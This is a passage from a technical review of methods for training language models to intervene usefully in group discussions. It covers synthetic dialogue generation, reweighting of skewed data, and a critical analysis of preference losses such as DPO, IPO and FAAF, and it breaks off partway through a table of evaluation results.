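The same design would suit friction interventions. A developer could show raters one moment in a card-task chat and have them choose among a question about somebody's reasoning, a question about the solution, a request for final agreement, and saying nothing. Ten raters' choices would show whether people agree that anyone should speak at all, which ordinary preference pairs never record. Raters outside the conversation would still have to guess what the group needed, and they would be expensive at these wages.

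### Controlling what the model writes

The easiest change to generation is to let the model answer "none" when the prompt asks for conflicts. Checking a labelled sample can then show whether the model missed understated doubts.

Lists of personalities and scenarios add variety, but *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) points out that a hand-written list contains only what its designer anticipated. Such a list also doesn't show how often each item occurs naturally, which is why each personality trait got the same share of the simulated Weights Task dialogues.

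#### GroupPersona

GroupPersona, which Liu and colleagues introduced in June 2026, takes both the list and the proportions from reference conversations. It was designed for conversations between a user and an assistant, and it has five steps:

1. A model gives each reference conversation 12 labels, such as the user's goal, politeness, persistence and reaction to a misunderstanding.
2. A program looks for labels that others predict. For example, users who give commands and have a single task tend to write short messages. A judge model rejects rules that look like accidents of the dataset.
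3. The program sets aside the predictable labels and groups conversations whose remaining labels are similar. Without this step, the 12 labels would form so many combinations that many groups would be tiny.
4. Each group gets a profile containing its defining behaviours, other common behaviours, and typical lengths for messages and conversations.
5. For each new dialogue, the program picks a group with a probability equal to its share of the reference conversations. The model playing the user receives the group's profile and the opening of a real conversation. The model playing the assistant doesn't see the profile.

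Average Jensen–Shannon divergence fell from 0.234 for the best competing method to 0.177, but the size of the drop varied across the four collections. The table shows the results for each collection alongside those of the best competing method for that collection. The last column gives the divergence between two samples of reference conversations.

| Reference conversations | Best other method | GroupPersona | Two reference samples |
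|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and general knowledge, basic | 0.232 | 0.148 | 0.030 |
| Tasks and general knowledge, varied | 0.252 | 0.228 | 0.024 |
| Reddit, basic | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.029 |
| Reddit, varied | 0.269 | 0.174 | 0.023 |

GroupPersona produced no gain on the basic Reddit collection. On average, it removed about a quarter of the divergence above the level expected between two reference samples.

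The grouping accounts for much of the improvement. When Liu and colleagues replaced the groups with random ones, the average rose to 0.245, slightly worse than the best competing method. Removing the typical lengths from the profiles raised it almost as much, to 0.243. One of the 12 labels records how long the user's messages are, so part of the gain comes from telling the model how much to write.

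Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the reference conversations in the two varied collections, wrote the synthetic dialogues and labelled both sets. The average gain remained when other models did the labelling or the writing, but the gain on the varied collection of tasks and general knowledge disappeared when Llama 3 did both the writing and the labelling. The researchers haven't tested whether a model trained on the dialogues behaves any better.

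Each collection had 1,000 reference conversations, which yielded between 73 and 104 groups. The card-task chats would supply about 500 conversations, and the ten Weights Task recordings are far too few. The profiles in a group discussion would also need to fit together, since a participant who objects needs another participant to disagree with. Step 5 reproduces the reference proportions, so a developer who wants to oversample disagreement would have to change the proportions at that step.

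#### Verbalized sampling

Verbalized sampling needs no reference conversations. It prompts the model for several responses and a probability for each. The prompt can request responses from the full range or only unlikely ones, for instance those with probabilities below 10 per cent. In the charity dialogues, Zhang and colleagues used this method at every turn of the person being asked to donate. They either had the model write five replies and chose one according to the stated probabilities, or left the number of replies to the model and chose one at random.

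With this prompting method, GPT-4.1 matched the human donations about as well as an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned on 739 human dialogues. GPT-4.1's replies were still harder to read than people's. Writing several candidates for every turn is also expensive, so the researchers left the more elaborate versions of the method out of this test.

Verbalized sampling was also tested on training data, though for mathematics. Three small models averaged 32.8 per cent on mathematics tests before further training. Training on 1,000 synthetic questions from an ordinary prompt lowered the average to 30.6 per cent, so uniform synthetic data can be worse than none. Training on questions from verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1 per cent.

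Asking for the probabilities may matter less than asking for several answers at once. In the same mathematics test, asking for a plain list of questions led to a score of 34.3 per cent, so the list alone brought more than half of the improvement over the ordinary prompt. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or slightly worse. In up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 93 per cent of the possible answers with the plain request and 87 per cent when also asked for probabilities. Those questions had fixed sets of short answers, so the result may not apply to dialogue.

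*SafeTalkCoach* (2026) raises a different objection, that the method varies single responses more than whole dialogues. For example, five wordings of one reply won't produce a chat in which somebody never types anything. A developer could instead ask the model for five outlines of a group discussion, each with a probability, and have it write them all out. The probabilities are only rough estimates, so the developer would still have to count how often each behaviour appears in the dialogues.

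#### Separate agents with private knowledge

When one model writes every speaker's lines, it can use facts that some of the speakers shouldn't know. *Is this the real life?* measured the effect in two tasks. In one, two strangers at a party had to find out whether they had a friend in common. When GPT-3.5 wrote the whole conversation, the friend's name came up on average 13 per cent of the way through. When separate agents played the strangers and each had only its own list of friends, the name came up 39 per cent of the way through.

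The other task was bargaining over a purchase. The single writer reached a deal in 94 per cent of conversations, while separate agents did so in 30 per cent. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on dialogues by a single writer, separate agents using the fine-tuned model reached a deal in 93 per cent. The experiment had no human rate for comparison, so 30 per cent may be too low. But the result shows that a model trained on one writer's dialogues can reproduce their excessive agreement almost completely.

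The experiment also included separate agents that could see each other's goals and secrets. They did about as well as the single writer at finding a mutual friend, but significantly worse at bargaining. Shared knowledge therefore seems to explain the easy success in finding the friend, but something else about writing the whole scene at once makes the characters settle when they bargain.

Separate agents need a model call for every turn. In this experiment, their dialogues were also wordier, and human raters found them less natural. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may write better turns. Private knowledge doesn't guarantee disagreement, since Shao's separate agents agreed more often than people did in the card task.

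#### Models trained to speak as users

Fine-tuning on human messages can remove more of an assistant's habits than a prompt can. Naous and colleagues built UserLM by training a model to write the person's side of about 344,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4o first summarised in general terms what each user wanted. UserLM then learned to predict the user's opening message from this summary, each later message from the summary and the conversation so far, and finally a marker that ends the conversation. Training the eight-billion-parameter version took 227 hours on four graphics processors.

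The result most relevant to disagreement is how often the simulated users stuck to their original question when an assistant failed to answer it and suggested another topic. UserLM did so 95 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o, playing a user, did so 71 per cent of the time. UserLM was also much better at ending conversations where real users had ended them.

As an assistant, GPT-4o scored an average of 74.6 per cent on coding and mathematics tasks when GPT-4o also simulated the user, and 57.4 per cent when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues see the lower score as a more realistic estimate of GPT-4o's performance. However, UserLM added demands that weren't in the original task at a rate of 43.8 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent for GPT-4o, so some of the tasks may have become harder. In the card task, a simulated participant could similarly invent a rule or a card.

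UserLM was trained on 344,000 conversations, far more than any collection of group discussions contains. A developer could fine-tune it on the card-task chats, but its original training data came from people asking an assistant for help, who seldom have to defend an answer to peers.

More data may not preserve rare behaviour. *DIAL* (2025) found that prompted models simulated users who were too compliant, and that fine-tuning on real conversations made the simulated users more like people. Wording became more varied as the training set grew from 10,000 to 40,000 samples, but between 40,000 and 160,000 the model learned common patterns at the expense of rare ones. A developer should therefore count rare acts at several points during training and may need to stop early.

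### Filtering and reweighting

If the dialogues already exist, a developer can correct the rates without generating anything new. When behaviour $k$ has share $q_k$ in the synthetic data and $p_k$ in the target, each example of it gets the weight

$$w_k=\frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

which multiplies its contribution to the training loss. Suppose probing makes up 25 per cent of synthetic messages and 12.4 per cent of human ones. Each probing message gets a weight of $12.4/25\approx0.50$ and every other message $87.6/75\approx1.17$. The weighted share of probing is then 12.4 per cent.

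Filtering would reach the same rate by discarding data, in this case about 58 per cent of the probing messages. Deleting a question but keeping its answer makes the dialogue incoherent, so filtering works better on whole dialogues or preference pairs.

Unequal weights make a dataset less informative, because some examples contribute little. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of example $i$. For the weights above, it is 92 per cent of the original size, so the loss is small.

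Rare acts are harder to correct by weighting. If disagreement makes up 0.08 per cent of 14,000 synthetic messages and should make up 0.8 per cent, each disagreement needs a weight of 10. The effective sample size is still 94 per cent of the actual size, but the set contains only about 11 disagreements, and weighting adds no new ones. The developer should therefore also report the number of distinct examples of each act.

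Reweighting can also weaken the length shortcut in the simulated Weights Task pairs, where the preferred intervention is the longer one about 80 per cent of the time. If the pairs with a longer preferred intervention had a weight of 0.625 and the others 2.5, length would no longer predict which intervention is preferred. This would reduce the effective number of pairs from about 56,700 to about 36,300. It might also remove some real information, because a longer intervention is sometimes better.

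Weights correct only the behaviours a developer has counted. If most of the synthetic probing consists of requests for final agreement, a weight of 0.50 on all probing leaves that mix unchanged and makes the few questions about reasoning even rarer. Finer categories help, but each has fewer examples. *SemaPop* (2026), which generates artificial populations for transport research, examines this trade-off. It uses weights to match chosen totals, such as the number of public transport users, and checks how this affects realistic combinations of attributes and the effective sample size.

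Weights can depend on the context too. Kuo, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM-Generated Data Are Equal*, trained one small model on 200 to 400 real examples and another on the synthetic data. Each synthetic example, with text $x$ and label $y$, then received the weight

$$w=\frac{\hat P(y\mid x)}{\hat Q(y\mid x)},$$

where $\hat P$ comes from the model of the real data and $\hat Q$ from the model of the synthetic data. An example counts for more if its label is likely in real data and the synthetic data underrate it. Before weighting, training on more than 3,000 synthetic examples gave worse results than training on the few hundred real ones in two of three tests. With the weights, the trained classifiers did better than with the standard loss.

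In group dialogue, $x$ could be the last few messages and $y$ the kind of act that follows. The weights would then correct both how often probing occurs in the data and where it occurs. However, the tests covered only text classification, and Kuo and colleagues assume that the synthetic texts cover roughly the same range as the real ones. GPT-4o's Weights Task dialogues are too uniform to meet that condition.

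Reweighting cannot restore a behaviour that never appears in the data, because any weight times zero is zero. *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026) reports this problem in a health survey generated by GPT. Everyone in the generated survey had health insurance, so adjusting the data later to match the real population could not produce anyone without it.

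*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes a way to correct simulated survey answers. The method first reweights the simulated respondents. If extreme answers are still missing, it changes as few scores as possible to match the human mean and spread. Editing a dialogue is harder than changing a survey score from 4 to 7, because a person or a model has to rewrite everything that follows an inserted objection.

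### Mixing human and synthetic data

Keeping human data in the training set protects against model collapse, and a small amount can help. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024) kept the size of the training set fixed and gradually replaced human examples with synthetic ones. Models trained only on synthetic data did worse than those trained only on human data, but replacing 125 of 5,000 synthetic examples with human ones reliably improved the models. The tasks were fact checking and question answering, where each example has a definite answer.

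Studies of pre-training, in which a model first learns from a huge body of text, disagree about the best proportion:

- *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) found stable performance with up to 20 per cent synthetic data and a marked decline beyond 30 per cent.
- *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) got the best results with about 30 per cent when the synthetic data were high-quality rewrites of web text. For text rewritten as questions and answers, the best share was about 50 per cent in small training runs and fell towards 30 per cent in larger ones.
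- *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found that the best share rose with the size of the model, from about 12.5 per cent at three billion parameters to 25 per cent at six billion.

These percentages are a poor guide for group dialogue because they come from studies that had plenty of human text. With 450 card-task chats left for training, a limit of 20 per cent would allow only 112 synthetic chats, which would hardly ease the shortage. At the ratio of 125 human examples in 5,000, the same 450 chats could be mixed with 17,550 synthetic ones. The sensible course is to train on several mixtures and compare the results on human chats left out of all of them.

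Mixing also dilutes rare acts, but extra weight on the human examples can make up for that. If there are four synthetic messages for every human one, and none of the synthetic messages contain disagreement, a weight of about 5 on the human disagreements would restore the human rate. This adds no new kinds of disagreement, but the model's examples of disagreement all come from people.

### Which remedy addresses which cause

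Most of the remedies address one or two causes, so a developer has to find out where the skew comes from before choosing among them.

| Cause | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| People seldom probe or disagree in recordings | Split information among participants, or group people with different first answers | Small, costly collections, and perhaps the wrong kind of disagreement |
| Preference training favours familiar answers | Verbalized sampling, or a plain request for several answers | Replies vary more than whole dialogues |
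| Each prompt asks for one typical dialogue | GroupPersona | Most of the divergence, and a need for many reference conversations |
| Assistants keep their habits in other roles | Models trained to speak as users | Little human group talk to train on |
| The prompt demands conflict | Allow the answer "none", then filter or reweight | Quiet doubts that the model overlooks |
| One writer knows what every speaker knows | Separate agents with private knowledge | Too much agreement, and textbook answers learned in training |
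| Scoring and pairing favour one kind of response | Varied candidates and human raters, or weights on the pairs | Biases that nobody has measured |
| Oversampling makes questions too frequent | Correct the detector's probabilities | Uncertainty about how often a question would help |
| New models learn from old models' output | Keep human data and give rare acts more weight | Few distinct examples of each rare act |

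## Training losses meant to tolerate skewed pairs

Besides correcting the data, researchers have looked for training losses that are less sensitive to skewed pairs or some doubtful labels. For group dialogue, the main attempt is the Frictional Agent Alignment Framework (FAAF), which Nath and colleagues propose as an alternative to DPO.

### How DPO depends on the sampled pairs

DPO relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a single score. When no set of scores fits the real preferences, the result is a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

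Take three possible interventions in the invented exchange over the cards E, T, 6 and 9:

- A asks what could be on the back of the 9.
- B asks whether the group has thought about all four cards.
- C asks whether everyone is happy with E and 6.

Suppose 75 per cent of judges prefer A to B, 75 per cent prefer B to C, and 75 per cent prefer A to C. No Bradley–Terry scores fit all three figures, because under the model, if A beats B by odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, A must beat C by 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. The table shows the best fit for two mixes of comparisons.

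| Comparison | True preference | Fit, all pairs equally common | Fit, A–C pairs ten times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 68% | 64% |
| B over C | 75% | 68% | 64% |
| A over C | 75% | 82% | 76% |

The judges' opinions are the same in both cases, but the fitted scores differ. The fit reproduces A's average win rate over the sampled comparisons, which is 75 per cent each time, but gets the separate rates wrong. Nath proves more generally that whenever Bradley–Terry scores can't match the true preferences, sampling the same responses in different proportions can change the scores.

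DPO also has trouble with weak preferences. Most datasets record one label per pair, so a pair on which judges would split 55 to 45 looks the same as one on which they would all agree. For either pair, DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, however large the margin gets. At the extreme, the rejected response has a probability of zero, and Nath shows that the probability it loses can go to text that appears in neither response instead of to the preferred one. A useful question could therefore become much rarer because a judge once slightly preferred something else. In practice, developers stop training long before this extreme, but near-ties are common, making up about 17 per cent of the UltraFeedback dataset by Nath's estimate.

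### IPO's finite target

Identity Preference Optimization, or IPO, which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces DPO's sigmoid with a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(m_\theta-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2\Big].$$

The margin $m_\theta$ is the same as in DPO, but it now has a finite target. The next table compares how strongly each loss pushes the margin up, with the scale chosen so that the squared error's target is 1.

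| Current margin | Push from DPO | Push from squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −1 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −4 |

DPO always pushes the margin up, though more weakly as the margin grows. The squared-error loss stops pushing at a target margin and pulls the margin back if it overshoots, which limits the damage a doubtful label can do.

The difference comes from what each method maximises. DPO's objective uses the log-odds that a judge will prefer a response, and IPO's uses the probability itself. A rise from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds 2.3 to the log-odds but only 0.9 percentage points to the probability, so near-certainty adds little to IPO's objective.

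IPO still depends on sampling because it maximises the probability of beating an alternative drawn from the sampling distribution. If a model such as GPT-4o supplies deliberately bad alternatives, nearly every reasonable intervention will beat them. Nath and colleagues also list IPO among the methods that depend on the data.

### FAAF's objective and loss

FAAF adds a written description of the frictive state, $\phi$, to the dialogue $x$. In the invented exchange, $\phi$ might be "Ana thinks odd numbers don't matter, while Ben has noticed that the 9 could have a vowel behind it." The theory involves two policies. The frictive-state policy $\pi_\phi$ writes this description, and the intervention policy $\pi_f$ then writes an intervention $f$. Their joint objective is

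$$\min_{\pi_\phi}\max_{\pi_f}\;\mathbb{E}\big[P(f\succ\phi\mid x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_f\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\mid\phi,x)+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\phi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\mid x)\big].$$

$P(f\succ\phi\mid x)$ is the probability that an expert would rather make the intervention than leave the conflict as it is. The intervention policy is trained to raise this probability, and the frictive-state policy is trained to find conflicts for which it stays low. Both are penalized for moving away from the reference model. At the optimum, the frictive-state policy gives extra weight to conflicts that the reference model's interventions handle badly.

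From this objective, Nath and colleagues derive a loss for ordinary preference pairs. It uses two log-ratio differences, one with the description and one without:

$$\Delta R=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(f_w\mid\phi,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(f_w\mid\phi,x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(f_l\mid\phi,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(f_l\mid\phi,x)},$$

$$\Delta R'=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(f_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(f_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(f_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(f_l\mid x)},$$

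$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FAAF}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(1-\beta(\Delta R+\Delta R'))^2\big].$$

Here $f_w$ is the preferred intervention and $f_l$ is the rejected one. $\Delta R$ measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the preferred intervention when the model is given the description, and $\Delta R'$ measures the same shift when it is given only the dialogue. One network implements both policies. Without $\Delta R$, the loss is the same as IPO's except for constants.

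The intuition is that either difference can make up for a small value of the other. Suppose GPT-4o has written a good question but described the conflict too vaguely to help. $\Delta R$ may then stay near zero, but the loss remains high until $\Delta R'$ reaches the target alone. If the dialogue is hard to follow but the description is clear, $\Delta R$ can contribute more toward the target.

However, the loss doesn't reproduce the contest between the two policies. The descriptions in the training pairs are fixed text from GPT-4o, so nothing searches for harder conflicts during training. The model trains on an easy conflict as many times as GPT-4o described it.

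### Whether FAAF escapes the skew

According to the abstract, FAAF's objective "decouples from data skew". According to an appendix, though, a finite dataset will bias the trained model, and the objective's combination of terms only reduces the effect of examples that appear more often or are of better quality.

The interventions A, B and C provide a simple test. Suppose the dataset contains all three comparisons, with A always preferred to B, B to C, and A to C. FAAF sets the same target of 1 for each. Let $u$ be the combined margin $\beta(\Delta R+\Delta R')$ for A over B, and $v$ the one for B over C. Log-ratios add up, so the margin for A over C has to be $u+v$. The three targets can't all hold, because 1 plus 1 is not 1. If the A–C pair appears $w$ times as often as each of the others, training minimises

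$$(1-u)^2+(1-v)^2+w(1-u-v)^2,$$

and the solution is $u=v=\frac{1+w}{1+2w}$.

| Frequency of the pairs | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| A–C ten times as common | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.05 |
| A–B ten times as common | 0.95 | 0.52 | 1.48 |

Frequency still affects the margins. In the last row, A's lead over B is nearly twice B's lead over C, although the dataset represents both preferences in the same way. The calculation uses only the sum of $\Delta R$ and $\Delta R'$, so IPO would give the same margins after rescaling. The second log-ratio difference therefore doesn't reduce the effect of frequency in this example.

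The friction datasets don't contain such triangles. The card-task data have one pair for each conflict. The simulated Weights Task data compare the worst of six interventions with each of the others, so a sufficiently flexible model could meet every target by placing the five better interventions exactly 1 above the worst. Repeating one of those pairs would then change nothing. But an intervention that GPT-4o scored 9 would have the same margin over the worst as one it scored 5, because the loss doesn't depend on the size of the score difference.

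Frequency still affects these datasets because one network must fit all the contexts. In about 80 per cent of the simulated Weights Task pairs, the preferred intervention is the longer one. Suppose a model uses only length and gives the longer intervention a margin $t$. The best $t$ minimises $0.8(1-t)^2+0.2(1+t)^2$, which gives $t=0.6$. If the preferred intervention were longer in only half the pairs, the best $t$ would be zero. Adding the description doesn't help, because $\Delta R$ and $\Delta R'$ compare the same two interventions, so the same one is longer in both.

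FAAF's fallback therefore protects against a poor description of the conflict, but not against a wrong label, a length shortcut or too many examples of one kind.

### Two faulty steps in the proof

The derivation starts well. For a fixed frictive state, the best intervention policy has the same form as in DPO, with $P(f\succ\phi\mid x)$ as the reward. Taking logarithms and subtracting one intervention from another gives

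$$P(f_1\succ\phi\mid x)-P(f_2\succ\phi\mid x)=\beta\,\Delta R,$$

where $\Delta R$ now compares $f_1$ with $f_2$ under the best policy. The normalising sum cancels, and $\Delta R'$ does not appear.

To bring it in, Nath and colleagues consider the probability that a policy keeps the frictive state when it is already in that state. They set this probability equal to

$$\pi(\phi\mid\phi,x)=\frac{\pi(\phi\mid x)}{\pi(f\mid x)}.$$

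This ratio is not a valid conditional probability. Their proof assumes that the policy either keeps the state, with probability $p$, or intervenes, with probability $1-p$, and that successive choices are independent. The probability of keeping the state a second time is then $p$, but the ratio equals the odds, $p/(1-p)$. When $p$ is 0.4, the ratio is 0.67, and when $p$ is 0.6, it is 1.5, which is impossible for a probability. Nath and colleagues rule out the second case by assuming that intervening is at least as likely as keeping the state, but the ratio is still wrong for any $p$ between zero and one half. A language model also has far more than two choices, since it spreads its probability over every possible text.

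This step is the only source of $\Delta R'$ in the loss. The direct calculation gives $\beta\Delta R$ and the published one gives $\beta(\Delta R+\Delta R')$ for the same quantity, so both can be right only if $\Delta R'$ is zero for every pair.

They also suggest using the ratio to decide when a model should intervene, but leave this for later work. The ratio compares the probabilities of two pieces of text, and longer text usually has a lower probability. In the card-task training data, the descriptions average 33 tokens and the preferred interventions 24, so this method could favour intervening simply because the interventions are shorter.

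The other fault is in the proof that the loss has a unique solution. The loss fixes only the sum of $\Delta R$ and $\Delta R'$. With the target scaled to 1, all of these have a loss of zero:

| $\beta\Delta R$, with the description | $\beta\Delta R'$, without it | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |

These are different policies. In the last row, training has made the model less likely to choose the better intervention whenever the description is missing. Raising one intervention's score with the description and lowering it by the same amount without the description changes the probabilities but not the loss. The proof omits this case and relies on the loss staying the same only if every intervention's score rises by the same amount, which doesn't affect the probabilities. It also relies on the minimum loss being zero, which is false for the triangle of A, B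 and C.

Separate targets for $\Delta R$ and $\Delta R'$ would rule out such trade-offs but also remove the fallback, since neither difference could make up for the other.

A third assumption is that the left side of the equation above equals the target of 1. This holds only if experts always prefer the better intervention to doing nothing and never prefer the worse one to doing nothing. In the simulated Weights Task data, the rejected interventions average 6 out of 10, so many of them are probably better than silence. Nath and colleagues get a target of 1 by using the preference between the two interventions instead.

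### Whether the loss can still work

FAAF's loss could be useful even if its derivation is incorrect. It trains a model to rank interventions both with and without a description. In Nath and colleagues' tests, the models received only the dialogue up to the point of intervention. $\Delta R'$, which leaves out the description, trains the model for exactly that situation, while $\Delta R$, which includes it, may teach the model to connect a question with the conflict behind it.

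The lack of a unique solution may also matter less than it seems. Both differences start at zero, and the loss multiplies their gradients by the same factor at each step, so nothing built into training favors raising one at the other's expense. Both kinds of margin grew during training. The full loss also had higher win rates than either half alone in most comparisons, though the FAAF and DPO runs also differed in batch size and learning rate.

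The training settings moved the method further from its theory. The reward in the objective is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, and at the optimum the odds between two interventions can change by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta$ set to 10, that factor is about 1.1, so the ideal policy would hardly differ from the reference model. In practice, Nath and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities over the tokens in each response. If $\Delta R$ and $\Delta R'$ share the target equally, each has to reach 0.05 per token. For two 24-token interventions, that multiplies the odds by $e^{1.2}\approx3.3$.

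The same arithmetic helps explain why small values of $\beta$ failed in their tests. With $\beta=0.01$, the two differences have to add up to 100 per token, which no usable model could reach.

The appendix also suggests that the fallback keeps raising the likelihood of good interventions, but the loss doesn't guarantee this. It contains only differences, which a model can widen by making the rejected intervention less likely. Nath and colleagues report that the log-probabilities of preferred interventions, given the description, tended to fall even as the margins grew.

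These results are compatible with FAAF being a better loss than DPO for this purpose, but they don't test whether it is robust to skew. To test that, researchers would have to do several training runs on the same pairs, repeating one kind of pair more often in each run, and check whether the model's behaviour changed less with FAAF than with DPO or IPO.

### Friction Preference Pairing

Other work from the same research programme changes how developers choose the pairs. In *Frictive Policy Optimization for LLMs* (April 2026), Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy describe a family of training methods for models that must decide whether to answer, clarify, verify, redirect or refuse. They extend a 2025 proposal and measure useful friction $F^+$ separately from harmful friction $F^-$.

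Useful friction is the expected reduction in uncertainty, so a question scores highly if the answer is likely to settle something. Harmful friction is a weighted sum of four faults:

- confidence that doesn't match the chance of being right
- contradiction of what has already been said
- danger, or a breach of rules
- settling on one reading of an ambiguous request without asking.

In the paper's example, someone tells a robot to put the red block on the tall stack next to the blue one, but there are two tall stacks and two blue blocks. Asking which stack the person means reduces uncertainty at little risk, while placing the block straight away may spoil the structure and doesn't reduce uncertainty.

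Friction Preference Pairing, one of the methods in the family, forms a pair only when one response is better on both measures:

$$F^+(h,y^+)>F^+(h,y^-)\quad\text{and}\quad F^-(h,y^+)<F^-(h,y^-),$$

where $h$ is the dialogue so far, $y^+$ the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one. This rule keeps out pairs in which one response wins only because it is longer or sounds more cautious, provided that the two measures are accurate.

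The rule also discards many comparisons. If the two measures are independent, one of two random responses is better on both about half the time. If useful and harmful friction are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the share falls to a third. The discarded pairs are not random, so the rule could introduce its own skew towards safe questions. For example, a challenge to somebody's reasoning may reduce a lot of uncertainty but carry some risk of being wrong, while "Sounds good" reduces none and carries almost no risk. Neither is better on both measures, so the two never form a pair, and the model never learns that the challenge would have been worth the risk.

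The loss is a logistic one like DPO's, but Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy write it without a reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FPP}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid h)-\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid h)\big)\big].$$

This makes a large difference for rare behaviours. The model in the earlier example starts out a hundred times more likely to request agreement than to ask about the 9. With $\beta=1$, DPO starts with a push of 0.5, which drops to 0.09 once the question has become ten times more likely relative to the request. Friction Preference Pairing starts at 0.99 and is still at 0.91 at that point, because the request remains ten times more likely than the question. It therefore pushes more strongly to make rare questions common. But nothing in the loss stops training from going too far, since it has neither a finite target nor a penalty for moving away from the reference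 model. Another method in the family does limit that movement, and allows more of it when the original model's behaviour looks risky. A developer could combine the two methods.

Nath and colleagues describe FAAF as an instance of Friction Preference Pairing, although their pairs come from GPT-4o's scores, not from separate measures of useful and harmful friction. Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy report no large-scale experiments, so nobody has yet shown that the pairing rule improves a trained model. The rule also relies on several automatic estimates, such as those of how confident a response sounds and what the user intends, and an error in any of them could mark the wrong response as preferred.

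One difficulty is deciding whose knowledge the measures should use. Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky (2026), in *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry*, studied 128 dialogues in which one person describes a route and another draws it on a slightly different map. Landmarks that appeared twice on one map and once on the other accounted for 7 per cent of landmark references but nearly half of the misunderstandings. Often the two people seemed to agree while thinking of different places.

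The researchers conclude that the friction measure is valid only when calculated from each participant's own point of view. In their test, a language model given the better-informed participant's map did better than one given both maps. The researchers didn't train a model with the loss. Their warning matters less for the card task, where everyone sees the same cards, than for tasks that split information among participants to produce more disagreement.

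### Losses for weak or doubtful preferences

Some losses try to account for how reliable each label is. The simplest approach is label smoothing, which Nath mentions as a common way to handle flipped labels. It treats every label as having a small chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. In DPO, this lowers the best margin for a pair from infinity to $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 2.2 when $\varepsilon=0.1$. This works if mistakes are spread evenly over the data. If a judge model nearly always underrates short questions, label smoothing weakens the bias without changing its direction.

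Nath and colleagues released Direct Reward Distillation and Policy-Optimization (DRDO) in 2024, and Nath presents it in the 2026 dissertation with an analysis of weak preferences. A separate reward model first learns from the preference pairs. The language model then learns to reproduce the difference between the rewards of two responses, using a squared-error loss. The target is near zero for a near-tie and larger for a clear preference, whereas FAAF sets it to 1 for both.

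This also solves the problem of the triangle. If the reward model scores A, B and C at 3, 2 and 1, the targets are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C, and 2 for A over C. The first two differences always sum to the third, so a flexible model can meet all three targets, however often each pair appears. But the skew can still enter earlier, through the reward model, which learns from the same pairs with a Bradley–Terry loss. Nath's proof shows that scores learned this way depend on how the pairs are sampled.

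Another part of DRDO's loss raises the probability of the preferred response. Its strength depends on the factor $(1-p_w)^\gamma$, where $p_w$ is the model's confidence that the preferred response is better and $\gamma$ is a positive setting. With $\gamma=2$, the factor is 0.01 when $p_w$ is 0.9, 0.25 when it is 0.5, and 0.81 when it is 0.1, where the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. Training therefore concentrates on pairs the model hasn't yet learned. This helps with unusual but correct examples, such as a rare question that is the right one to ask. It also gives extra weight to wrong labels, because a model that has learned the general pattern will assign those a low $p_w$ too.

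To test DRDO, Nath trained a small Phi-3 model on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. One version used all 44,709 pairs. Another used about 10,000 pairs in which the annotators were confident and the summaries differed more, and a third used about 10,000 in which the annotators were unsure and the summaries were similar. The models then summarised 1,000 news articles, and GPT-4o compared the results.

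| Training pairs | DRDO's win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| All | 80.8% |
| Confident annotators, different summaries | 79.1% |
| Unsure annotators, similar summaries | 79.8% |

DRDO did much better than DPO in all three cases, even though the articles were unlike the training posts. But its lead was almost the same on the unsure pairs, where it should have been clearly larger if DRDO's main strength were handling weak preferences. On a separate set of 805 general instructions, DRDO won 16.0 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, and DPO won 11.0 per cent. A model trained by reinforcement learning with the same reward model won 13.7 per cent, so about half of DRDO's lead over DPO may come simply from having a separate reward model.

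## Testing whether the trained model helps a group

The published tests of FAAF involve no human groups. In one test, judge models compare FAAF's interventions with those of other models. In another, simulated participants respond to FAAF's interventions. The evidence that a model's questions can help real people comes from systems built in other ways.

### Scores for single interventions

Nath and colleagues gave each trained model dialogues from the test sets, cut off at the point where it had to intervene. GPT-4o then compared the model's intervention with one from the starting model, a version of Llama 3 8B trained only to imitate GPT-4o's highest-scoring interventions. It rated both on seven qualities, such as relevance and how thought-provoking they were, and picked an overall winner. It made each comparison twice, with the order swapped. The table gives the win rates over the starting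 model, with standard errors. PPO is the older method of reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

| Test dialogues | PPO | IPO | DPO | FAAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
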